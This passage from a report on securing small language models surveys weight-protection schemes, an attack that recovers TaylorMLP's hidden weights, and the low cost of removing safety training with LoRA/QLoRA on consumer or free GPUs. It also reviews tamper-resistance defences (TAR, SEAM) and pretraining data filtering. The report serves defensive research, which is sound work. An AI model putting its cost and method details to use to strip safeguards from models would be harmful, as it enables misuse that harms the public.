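The two systems would affect misuse very differently. AegisGuard leaves the underlying model outside the TEE, so a thief loses the developer's specialist additions but keeps the general abilities that a criminal would probably want. CoreGuard is more relevant to preventing misuse. Li and colleagues worry that an attacker who can't recover the true weights might still fine-tune the protected copy into something useful. A defence that reliably prevented this would also stop the attacker from training away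 the model's refusals.

It is too early to count on that. Nayan and colleagues tried published attacks and defences on models from real apps and found that some performed worse than their inventors had reported. Others needed a lot of computing power and energy, or had no public code. Attackers have also broken some newer defences. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (August 2026) describes a successful attack on one called ArrowCloak. The favourable results for CoreGuard and AegisGuard come from their designers, and these defences also have to survive attacks that their designers didn't think of.

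### Releasing the weights in altered form

A developer can also avoid special hardware altogether and ship a mathematically altered version of the weights. The user can run this version, but ideally can't work back to the original. (A watermark, by contrast, helps an owner recognise a copy but doesn't prevent copying.) In a 2024 scheme called TaylorMLP, the developer replaces some of the weights in each layer with the coefficients of a Taylor series, a sum of powers that approximates a function near a chosen point:

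f(z) ≈ θ₀ + θ₁(z − z₀) + θ₂(z − z₀)² + … + θ_N(z − z₀)^N.

The developer mixes the original weights into the coefficients θ. The user receives these coefficients and calculates the sum, which typically takes up to eight times as long as using the weights directly. The developer makes this slow on purpose, to discourage large-scale abuse and to reserve the fast version for authorised customers.

TaylorMLP's inventors supported its security with informal arguments, so Yang and colleagues wrote down precise definitions to test it against. Their most basic one takes the form of a game. The developer trains a model with weights W and releases an altered version W′. An attacker A sees W′ and produces a guess, W*. The attacker's advantage is the probability that the guess is close enough to the original:

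Adv(A) = Pr[W* ≈ W].

The scheme is secure against weight recovery if this probability is negligible for every attacker with realistic computing power. Yang and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which no attacker can get the same answers with less computation than running the released version takes. A scheme that meets this standard also resists weight recovery, because an attacker who could recover the original weights with little computation could run those instead.

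TaylorMLP failed at its basic task of hiding weights. Yang and colleagues attacked six models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and recovered between 99.76% and 100% of the hidden weights, each to within 1% of its true value. The smallest model took 20 seconds and cost one cent. The largest, Llama 2 13B, had 2.8 billion hidden weights, and they recovered all of them in less than ten minutes for 22 cents. An attacker who recovers the original weights also avoids the slowdown that TaylorMLP deliberately imposes.

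The result counts against only one scheme, and Yang and colleagues hope that designers will use their definitions to build better ones. But the stricter standard will be hard to meet. They note that quantising the released version can sometimes make it run faster, which would count as a successful attack. Even if a scheme hid the weights perfectly, the customer would still have a working model, so an attacker could query it for as long as necessary and train a student model on the answers.

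## Running and retraining a stolen model on one consumer graphics card

Someone who has copied a small model's weights can usually run the model at home immediately. Retraining it, a common way to remove its refusals, used to take far more memory than a consumer card has. Two techniques, from 2021 and 2023, closed most of that gap, and the computing needed to remove a small model's safety training now costs a few dollars or less. But the published prices are for open-weight models and exclude some of what someone who stole a closed model would need.

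### Memory for running and for retraining

At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 4 gigabytes. The card also needs working space, mainly to store intermediate results for every token of the conversation so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. For Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's open-weight models, these results take up about a gigabyte for every 8,000 tokens. The model and its working space therefore fit on an 8-gigabyte card, which is at the bottom of the consumer range.

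Speed is rarely a problem at this size. The card has to read every weight from its memory once to produce each token. A modest card reads roughly 250 gigabytes a second, so with a 4-gigabyte model it can produce at most about 60 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

Conventional retraining needs much more memory because the computer has to store several numbers for each weight. For every batch of examples, it calculates a gradient, which shows which way and how strongly to move each weight to bring the model's answers closer to the desired ones. The most common training algorithm, Adam, also keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its past gradients and one of their squares, and uses them to set the size of the next change. Since the changes are often tiny, the computer makes them on a second, more precise copy of the weights. *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on saving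 memory in training, adds up the bytes for each weight:

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (precise copy) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 16.

Training all 8 billion parameters at 16 bytes each takes 128 gigabytes of memory, which is 32 times the size of the 4-bit file and four times what the largest consumer cards hold. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 16-byte figure. *BAdam* (2024) gives 18 bytes because it counts the gradient at higher precision.

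These figures are for the conventional method and can be reduced. *BAdam* proposes updating the model one block at a time, so that the computer stores the gradients, averages and precise copy only for the current block. With D equal blocks, the memory needed falls to 2 + 16/D bytes per weight. An 8-billion-parameter model in 32 blocks would need 20 gigabytes plus working space, which might just fit on a 24-gigabyte card. Full retraining at home may therefore be possible, although removing safety training seldom requires it.

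### How low-rank adaptation closes the gap

Low-rank adaptation, the adapter method introduced earlier, avoids most of the cost by leaving the original weights alone. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the guess that adapting a model to a new task requires only a simple kind of change to its weights. A language model consists largely of matrices, or grids of weights, and each one multiplies the numbers that reach it. If x is the input to a matrix W, the output with an adapter is

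h = Wx + BAx.

W stays frozen, and training changes only A and B, which are long, thin matrices. Their shared narrow dimension is the rank. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, while A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula for the count of trained numbers, which is the rank times the sum of the matrix's two dimensions:

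8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536.

That is 0.4% of the original matrix. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can affect every part of the matrix, but only in the patterns that a rank of 8 allows. B starts as all zeros, so training begins with exactly the original model. Afterwards, the user can keep the adapter as a separate file or add BA to W, which produces an ordinary weights file that runs as fast as the original.

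The gradients, averages and precise copy now take up very little memory, because the computer needs them only for the adapter. *FinLoRA* (2024), a study of fine-tuning for financial tasks, trained 4.72 million parameters in a rank-8 adapter for Llama 3 8B. At 16 bytes each, they would occupy about 76 megabytes. But the frozen weights must also be in memory, because the model can't produce an answer or learn from it without them. This is why, when Hu and colleagues cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, by a factor of 10,000, memory use fell only from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

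Quantisation deals with the frozen part. It had previously helped people run models but not train them. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so a small correction would usually disappear in the rounding. Frozen weights don't receive any corrections. Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), in *QLoRA*, stored them at 4 bits, converted them back to 16 bits whenever a calculation needed them, and kept the adapter itself at 16 bits. In their tests this worked as well as ordinary 16-bit fine-tuning. The measurements in *FinLoRA* for Llama 3 8B show how much memory the method saves:

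| Bits per frozen weight | Size of the weights | Memory used in training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16.1 GB | 30.9 GB |
| 8 | 8.0 GB | 11.4 GB |
| 4 | 4.0 GB | 8.3 GB |

The job barely fits on the largest consumer cards at 16 bits. At 4 bits, it needs slightly more memory than an 8-gigabyte card has, but it fits easily on a 12-gigabyte card.

Dettmers and colleagues trained a 33-billion-parameter model, near the top of the range this report counts as small, in under 12 hours on a single consumer GPU. They also reduced the memory needed to train a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 gigabytes to under 48, but that is still more than a consumer card holds.

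In *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, Avinash (2025) fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters for ordinary tasks on an inexpensive 8-gigabyte card. The runs took 16 to 58 minutes and used 6.2 to 8.1 gigabytes of memory. That is about as much as the 4-bit run on the much larger Llama, because memory use also depends on the software and on how much text the card processes at once. Avinash warned that bigger models might not fit. The card draws at most 115 watts, so the longest run used about a tenth of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, worth a few cents.

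### The falling price of removing safety training

Much of the evidence on the price of removing safeguards comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies the misuse of AI. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used one GPU and less than $200 to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On their own set of 783 harmful requests, the original 70-billion-parameter model refused 95% and the altered one 0.6%. General ability did not suffer, as the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, went from 62% to 63%. At the 8-bit precision they used, the largest model needed 70 to 80 gigabytes of memory, which is too much for a consumer card.

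In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used a standard adapter method to remove the safeguards from Llama 3 8B in 5 minutes for less than $0.50. The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the time for the smaller model to about a minute. Volkov reports that removing safeguards took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022 and tens in 2023.

The 5-minute run used an A100, a data-centre card with at least 40 gigabytes of memory, so it is weak evidence of what home hardware can do. Volkov also ran the job on a T4, which a cloud service offered for free, and it took 30 minutes. The T4 is a data-centre card too, but an old one with 16 gigabytes of memory, about the same as a mid-range gaming card. The slower run is therefore better evidence that the owner of a consumer card could do the job.

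Kumar (2024), in *Overriding Safety Protections of Open-Source Models*, independently retrained another 8-billion-parameter Llama on free T4s, starting from a copy already quantised to 4 bits. The copies on phones and in browsers are usually quantised, and a thief who has only such a copy can apparently still retrain it. The share of unsafe answers rose from 59% to 94%. The initial 59% is surprisingly high for a model with its safety training intact, so the experiment is weaker evidence than Volkov's about how much protection the retraining removed.

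The drop from $200 to $0.50 overstates how far the cost fell. Lermen and colleagues' budget paid for creating the training data as well as renting the GPU, and they retrained a model almost nine times as large as Llama 3 8B. Volkov reused data from Palisade's earlier projects and counted only the GPU. For the two 70-billion-parameter models, the fairest comparison is under $200 with the data against under $2.50 without it.

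Volkov expected the cost to fall by another factor of two to ten in 2025. Whether it did hardly matters, because 50 cents is already too little to deter anyone. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Financial Times removed the guardrails from a Llama 3.3 model in less than 10 minutes, using free software made for the purpose and no specialist hardware. A newspaper test is less thorough than a research paper, but this one shows that the job no longer requires a machine-learning laboratory.

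### What the price leaves out

The computing costs little, but someone also has to know how to retrain the model, obtain suitable examples and test whether the altered model works well.

Removing safeguards now takes less skill than it used to. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that it once took "a more informed and persistent actor" and is now much easier for the average person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, says that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Anyone who has stolen a model is probably in that group.

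For open-weight models, one skilled person can also do the work for everyone else. Volkov noted that an attacker could share an adapter of less than 100 megabytes, which anybody could attach to their own copy of Llama. But an adapter generally works properly only on the weights it was trained against, so the first person to steal a closed model would have to train a new one. Every price quoted here is for a published model that free software already supported. A closed model may have an unusual architecture that such software doesn't support, and the thief would then have to write code to run and train it. No published experiment seems to have measured the cost of writing that code, which could easily exceed the cost of the computing.

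Data is a smaller obstacle. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even fine-tuning designed to resist tampering.

Refusals are easy to count, but a model that has stopped refusing may still give useless answers. Volkov acknowledged that the usual measure of success counts any attempt to reply, even gibberish. The altered Llama 3 kept its scores on multiple-choice tests, but Volkov judged the quality of its harmful answers only by eye.

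Kumar found that retraining made the model much easier to mislead. The retrained model answered 52% of trivia questions correctly, against 55% for the original. When Kumar put a false statement in front of each question, the original's accuracy fell to 49% and the retrained model's to 29%. Kumar's training was short and the result comes from one model, so it shows only that careless retraining can do damage. Lermen and colleagues' scores suggest that careful retraining can avoid it.

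Finding a good version may take several attempts. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) made 40 trial runs for each pairing of model and attack, and accepted only results that kept most of the model's ability. At Volkov's price, 40 runs would cost $20, so the main obstacle is the time and knowledge needed to judge the results. This obstacle is greater for some crimes than for others. A fraudster can read an email and see whether it is persuasive, but somebody who wants technical instructions because they don't understand the subject can't tell whether a confident answer is correct.

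### Removing refusals and adding knowledge

Safety training mostly affects whether a model answers a request. Removing it gives access to the knowledge already in the model, which may be limited if the model is small. Making the model better at a dangerous task takes separate, much more expensive work.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's adversarial tests of gpt-oss. The tests mainly used the version with about 120 billion parameters, which is larger than the small models this report covers. Training it to stop refusing was straightforward. Its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

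Wallace and colleagues then tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget that might reach millions of dollars. A novice would lack the expertise to assemble some of the data. The model's scores on many biology tests rose substantially, though partly because it had stopped refusing. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and overall it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. The researchers had not expected dramatic gains, because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive training of the same kind before its release. A less thoroughly trained model might have more room to improve.

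In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on hazardous biology from a training dataset, then trained models on it from scratch. The models have 6.9 billion parameters, small enough for a home computer. They had never learned the hazardous material, so an attacker would have to teach it to them. They substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Safety measures added after the main training have tended to fail within a few dozen steps.

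A consumer card could process that much text, but slowly. Avinash's card handled around 500 tokens a second. At that rate, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would take about a week to process 300 million tokens. If speed falls in proportion to size, the larger model would take about a month. A determined person could attempt this at home, but O'Brien and colleagues' models still knew little of the filtered material after that much training. The attacker would also have to find the right text and recognise when the model had learned it properly.

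An easier way to make up for a model's missing knowledge is to put the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. The attacker has to find the information first, and the model can only help explain and apply it. Many crimes, such as email fraud, need no specialist knowledge.

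## Why safety training comes off, and attempts to make it stay

Retraining can remove a small model's refusals for less than a dollar because safety training changes the model so little. A model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, its original training on a vast amount of text. Safety training comes later, uses far less data and leaves that knowledge in place.

### What safety training changes

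*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) compares a model before and after three common kinds of safety training. To isolate the change, it uses an artificial language in which every request combines a task with an object. Neither is usually dangerous alone. For example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not.

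All three kinds had much the same effect. Each layer of a language model multiplies incoming numbers by grids of weights, and for a grid W there can be inputs x that it turns into zeros:

Wx = 0.

Safety training adjusted the weights slightly, so that unsafe requests fell largely into this group of inputs while safe ones were processed much as before. The model's internal activity then formed separate clusters for safe and unsafe requests. Similar clusters appeared in the safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The result also helps explain why jailbreaks work. A successful jailbreak produces internal activity close to that of a safe request, so the adjustment has little effect on it.

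Arditi and colleagues state their finding in the title of a 2024 paper that Hossain and colleagues cite, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. While a model processes a request, its internal state at each layer is a list of numbers, often several thousand. We can picture that list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction as one fixed combination of the numbers. If refusal depends mainly on how far the point lies along one direction, it is a tiny part of what the model computes, and someone can remove it while leaving almost everything else intact. This fits Lermen and colleagues' finding that their altered Llama lost no general knowledge.

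Retraining can weaken refusals even when nobody intends it to. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on ordinary questions and answers, with all safety-related questions removed. Each fine-tuned model complied with substantially more of 440 unsafe requests than the original did.

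New training material seems to cause most of the weakening in safeguards. When Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, its compliance with unsafe requests rose much less. They also found that two runs differing only in their random starting point produced models that complied with 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. A developer who tests one fine-tuned copy therefore has only a rough idea of how safe the next will be. A thief who adapts a stolen model for a legitimate business may weaken its safeguards by accident.

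### Every model in TamperBench gave way

Researchers have tested tamper resistance with different attacks, models and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on many models. They chose 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

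The tests applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. Two were harmless fine-tuning of the sort Fraser and colleagues studied, and six retrained the model on harmful examples in different ways. The ninth left the weights unchanged and disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran. An automatic grader then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how far they complied and how specific and convincing they were. This is more demanding than counting refusals, since evasive or vague replies score low, but a convincing answer can still score high when it is wrong.

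Hossain and colleagues accepted a tampered model only if it lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test mentioned earlier. The untouched Qwen3-8B answered 59% of the questions correctly, so a tampered version had to score at least 53%. When they dropped the limit and looked only for the most harmful answers, one kind of retraining produced a version that scored 18%, not far above the 10% or so expected from guessing. A model that damaged would be of little use to a criminal, even though it no longer refused harmful requests.

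The 560-question sample used to test the models is a narrow measure of ability, though it seems to have been a fair one. When a model's score on it fell by at least 10%, its scores for conversation, following instructions, mathematics and programming also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

Even with the limit in place, at least one kind of tampering pushed every model above 0.74 on the harmfulness scale. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter chat model scored 0.64 before anyone tampered with it, so its final 0.90 reflects weak safety training as much as tampering.

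The developers' ordinary training made little difference to how harmful the models ended up. Companies usually publish both a base model, which has only been pretrained, and a version trained further for conversation. In the Qwen3 family, the conversational versions ended up somewhat less harmful than the base models. In the Llama 3 family, they ended up more harmful. The two versions refused about equally often, so the difference was apparently that the conversational versions wrote better answers.

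Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on two larger models. Under one kind of harmful retraining, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. Under a different attack, the two Qwen models reached 0.88 and 0.89. Two larger models are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't suggest that larger models are harder to retrain for harm. Removing safeguards is cheaper for small models, as the prices in the previous section show, but nobody has shown that their safety training is weaker.

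### Simulating the attack in advance

If ordinary safety training is too shallow, a developer can try to train refusal so that it survives retraining. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR, for Tampering Attack Resistance. The developer repeatedly simulates an attack on the model, looks at how the attacked copy behaves, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will work less well. In simplified form, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

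a × average of H(attack(θ)) + b × R(θ).

Here attack(θ) means the weights after a simulated attack. H is large if the attacked model has regained the harmful ability, and R is large if the defended model has lost useful abilities. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two aims. Ordinary safety training optimizes only the model's behavior before an attack.

How well this works depends largely on how the developer defines H. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked model for predicting harmful text badly, it learned to disrupt the attacker's first few training steps, but its ability to predict harmful text then recovered. They had more success rewarding the model for uncertainty, which led it to spread its predictions over many possible next words. Eventually it stayed uncertain throughout the simulated attack.

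"Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs" tested a defence called TAR on Llama 3 8B, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. The undefended model answered 70.5% correctly. The TAR version averaged 35.2% across 26 different attacks, while models with earlier defences recovered to between 61% and 66%. But TAR also reduced the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

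TAR did much less to protect the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In tests by Tamirisa and colleagues, such requests succeeded 63.9% of the time after tampering, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. They acknowledged that protection varied when an attack differed from those in the simulation, which matters because an owner can't know in advance which attack a thief will choose.

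TamperBench found less protection and a greater loss of capability. The TAR version's worst-case harmfulness was about 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. Before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Eight points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest came from wrong answers. A developer who used this version would give every legitimate customer a much worse model to make a thief's copy slightly less harmful.

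### Making harmful retraining ruin the model

SEAM, which Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, introduced, accepts that a thief will retrain the model and tries to make the result worthless. It relies on the gradients described in the previous section. Let g_h be the gradient for harmful examples and g_b the gradient for ordinary ones. An attacker who takes a small training step of size η on harmful examples moves the weights from θ to θ − ηg_h. The model's error on ordinary tasks then changes by approximately

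−η (g_h · g_b).

The product in brackets is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the attacker's step then improves ordinary performance or at least does not harm it. When they point in opposite directions, the product is negative and the step increases the error on ordinary tasks. SEAM trains the model until the gradients oppose each other. It also makes harmful answers less likely at the start, so the attacker has to take more steps and does more damage to ordinary performance. Another part of the training keeps the model refusing as it should.

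The defence lowered Llama 2 7B's average score on four general tests only slightly, from 51.6% to 50.8%. Weak attacks failed to make the defended model harmful, and the strongest pushed its general score below 30%, close to guessing on some of the tests. The results were similar when the attacks used kinds of harmful request that SEAM's training had not included. The strongest of those attacks brought the undefended model's harmfulness to 77.5% and left its general score at 48.9%, while the defended model scored zero for harmfulness and 26.6% for general ability. Wang and colleagues report similar behaviour in other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

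"Self-destructive" is a slightly misleading name, because only the retrained copy is ruined. A thief still has the original file and can try again with a gentler method. At less than a dollar an attempt, losing a few copies does little to deter them. SEAM therefore works only if no affordable form of retraining can remove the refusals while keeping the abilities. Wang and colleagues left attacks designed to do this for future research.

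Hossain and colleagues ran repeated trials to look for such a combination. They did not test SEAM, but they tested Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), which also aims to make a model worse when someone retrains it on harmful material. On two models with SDD, average harmfulness after malicious tampering was within 0.04 of the figure without it. SDD works differently from SEAM, so its failure doesn't prove that SEAM would fail, but it is a reason to wait for independent tests of SEAM.

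### Why the inventors' results don't last

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found cheap ways to defeat these defences, to varying degrees, without retraining the model.

Other defences have done no better than TAR in independent tests. Hossain and colleagues tested seven defences, including TAR, on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks without damaging the model. Two defences cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to below 0.10, but average harmfulness after malicious tampering was still at least 0.70. TAR lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

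Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other people attack the same defences, the best last several hundred steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also gives this figure. One reason for the gap is that inventors tend to test their defences against attacks of a fixed length. *A Few Steps Further* (2026), which tests six defences, points out that the developer has to finalise the defence before release, while the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. A defence that seems strong at the end of its inventors' test can wear away if the attacker keeps training.

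These defences can still be useful against a weaker attacker. Hossain and colleagues also tested a short attack in which only a small share of the training examples were harmful. A defence called Booster, tuned for that attack, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its own servers, because it can limit how long they train and screen their data, but it can't do either with a stolen copy.

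Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone with enough data and training can undo any model's safeguards. In their view, a defence can only make removal burdensome enough to put people off. The burden of removing refusals is currently small.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Kuo and colleagues conclude from their results that lasting safety will probably require models that lack the harmful knowledge rather than merely decline to share it. Removing a model's refusals won't reveal something it never learned. The most direct way to keep harmful knowledge out of a model is to remove the relevant text before pretraining.

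O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance*, the experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models described in the previous section. Software searched each training document for terms associated with hazardous biology. The stricter version of the filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In the milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model on 550 billion tokens.

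O'Brien and colleagues had to test carefully whether the filtered models lacked this knowledge, because somebody who always picks the longest answer gets 46% right on the standard four-option test of this material. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test that scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare them. On that version the filtered models did about as well as chance, and they showed no loss on tests of unrelated subjects.

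The filtered models also didn't regain the missing knowledge through harmless fine-tuning, which quickly undid the defences that O'Brien and colleagues had added to other models after training. More strikingly, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, but O'Brien and colleagues don't consider that a large number. An attacker who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands. The researchers expect the shortage of good training text to be a greater obstacle. The relatively harmless documents and test questions used in this research cost more than $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to collect.

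O'Brien and colleagues tested only models that had no training for conversation and were weaker than other open-weight models of their size. They measured factual knowledge related to biological threats, not the ability to carry one out. As the previous section explained, the filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the subject comes up, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences they tried stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

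### Follow-up studies in 2026

The idea has since gained support. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes filtering as apparently one of the most durable defences, but advises developers not to rely on it alone. Later studies have tried to make the filter more precise and its effects harder to reverse, and one has questioned what O'Brien and colleagues' result means.

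Removing whole documents can discard useful text, because an article may contain only a sentence or two of dangerous material. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers used medicine as a stand-in for the dangerous subject and tried to preserve biology, the most closely related subject.

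The largest model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one-thirtieth of the computing. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, lost a little ability in biology and none in other subjects. Restoring its ability to predict medical text took 13 times as much retraining data as it did for a model that had learned medicine and then gone through a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase a subject after training.

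Developers can combine filtering with refusal training, although some researchers had worried that a model can't learn to refuse questions on a subject it has never seen. When Rathi and Radford gave their models the same refusal training, the token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The type of filter matters, because the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

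Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added active suppression to filtering. They trained models on filtered text, but after every 50 steps they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed, which made the models worse at predicting medical text. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one on such text, an attacker needed about 20 times as much retraining data as after filtering alone.

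The absolute amounts are tiny despite the impressive multiple, at 2.09 million tokens instead of 0.10 million. At the 500 tokens a second Avinash measured on a consumer card with a slightly larger model, processing them would take about 70 minutes instead of three or four. The unfiltered model had not learned much medicine, so the attacker had little to catch up on. Even after the suppressed model had caught up on medical text, it still did worse than the filtered one on medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi's method may well slow an attacker much more in a capable model, but nobody has yet tested it on one.

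In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the resistance measured in *Deep Ignorance* may largely reflect how the weights are written, and not the information the model lacks, which is the usual explanation. Their test on O'Brien and colleagues' models lasted only about 300 training updates, so it doesn't show how those models would compare after 10,000. It also doesn't show that the filtered model contained hidden knowledge of the missing biology. But it does weaken the inference that a model lacks knowledge because it relearns slowly, and that inference is the basis for the best evidence that filtering gives lasting protection.

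### Which harms filtering could cover

Filtering training data is most promising for dangers that depend on specialist knowledge. Casper and colleagues reviewed the research and concluded that removing text about a whole field of science or engineering can make a model's safeguards more durable, but removing toxic language, examples of compliance with harmful requests, or very narrow scientific topics does not.

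O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a filter can find and remove precise facts because they come from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness, or willingness to help with anything, doesn't depend on particular facts and can emerge from ordinary text. They also suggest that a model that has seen fewer bad examples may be worse at recognising what it should refuse. In two earlier studies they discuss, models trained on text with less toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to attack with certain prompts.

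By the same reasoning, filtering would do little to prevent fraud. A model learns to write persuasive emails from millions of innocent examples, and no developer could remove them all and still have a useful writing assistant. Harassment and propaganda also depend mainly on general skill with language. Filtering therefore offers the least protection against these crimes, which are also the ones that require the least capability from a small model.

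Hacking falls in between. Writing an attack on software takes specialist knowledge, but programmers need much of the same knowledge to find and repair flaws. Casper and colleagues regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate the knowledge needed for attacks from the knowledge needed for repairs. A developer could remove detailed accounts of attacks and keep general lessons on secure programming, but a capable model might work out the missing parts from what remained.

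Filtering can also fail in a field where it ought to work. Casper and colleagues cite Wallace and colleagues' tests of gpt-oss, in which one attempt at filtering was ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, but developers seldom publish how much text they remove or how they choose it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that researchers still don't know which training content produces which abilities. Some developers of biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, already leave out data on certain viruses. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that findings from language models may not apply to biological models.

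### Whether small models lose less

A model that summarises messages on a phone has no need of virology, so it loses little if that knowledge is filtered out. The reason is its narrow purpose rather than its size, since a large model with the same purpose could do without the knowledge too. The example therefore doesn't show that filtering harms small models less, as a developer might expect.

Greater size alone doesn't seem to reduce the damage that removing one subject does to related ones. Glarou and Jaggi compared each of four models with an unfiltered model of the same size. The last two columns of the table show how much worse each model was at predicting the right answers to questions about biology, the subject closest to the one they removed. Higher numbers mean more damage.

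| Parameters | Retraining needed with suppression, relative to filtering alone | Biology loss, filtering alone | Biology loss, filtering and suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 3.1 times | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| 224 million | 4.1 times | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 521 million | 13.5 times | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 1,030 million | 20.4 times | 0.44 | 0.59 |

With filtering alone, the damage to biology knowledge shows no clear trend with model size. With suppression added, the smallest model lost the most biology knowledge and gained the least protection. The largest model's advantage may come partly from the gentler suppression it received, but the three smaller models, which all had the same treatment, show the same pattern. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a small model may take longer to develop separate representations of neighbouring subjects, so suppressing one damages the other.

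Rathi and Radford also found that filtering became more effective as models grew, so the smallest models benefited least. But all these models are tiny, even by the standards of this report. The trend may not continue to 7 or 40 billion parameters, and a model with 100 million parameters has little dangerous knowledge to remove anyway.

The more practical difficulty for small models is that many developers build on somebody else's open-weight model and can't filter the text it was trained on. Distillation may offer a way round this. O'Brien and colleagues describe a study by Lee and colleagues in which new student models, trained on curated data, did not pick up the unwanted ability. But those models had at most 500 million parameters, and the attacks on them lasted no more than 500 steps.

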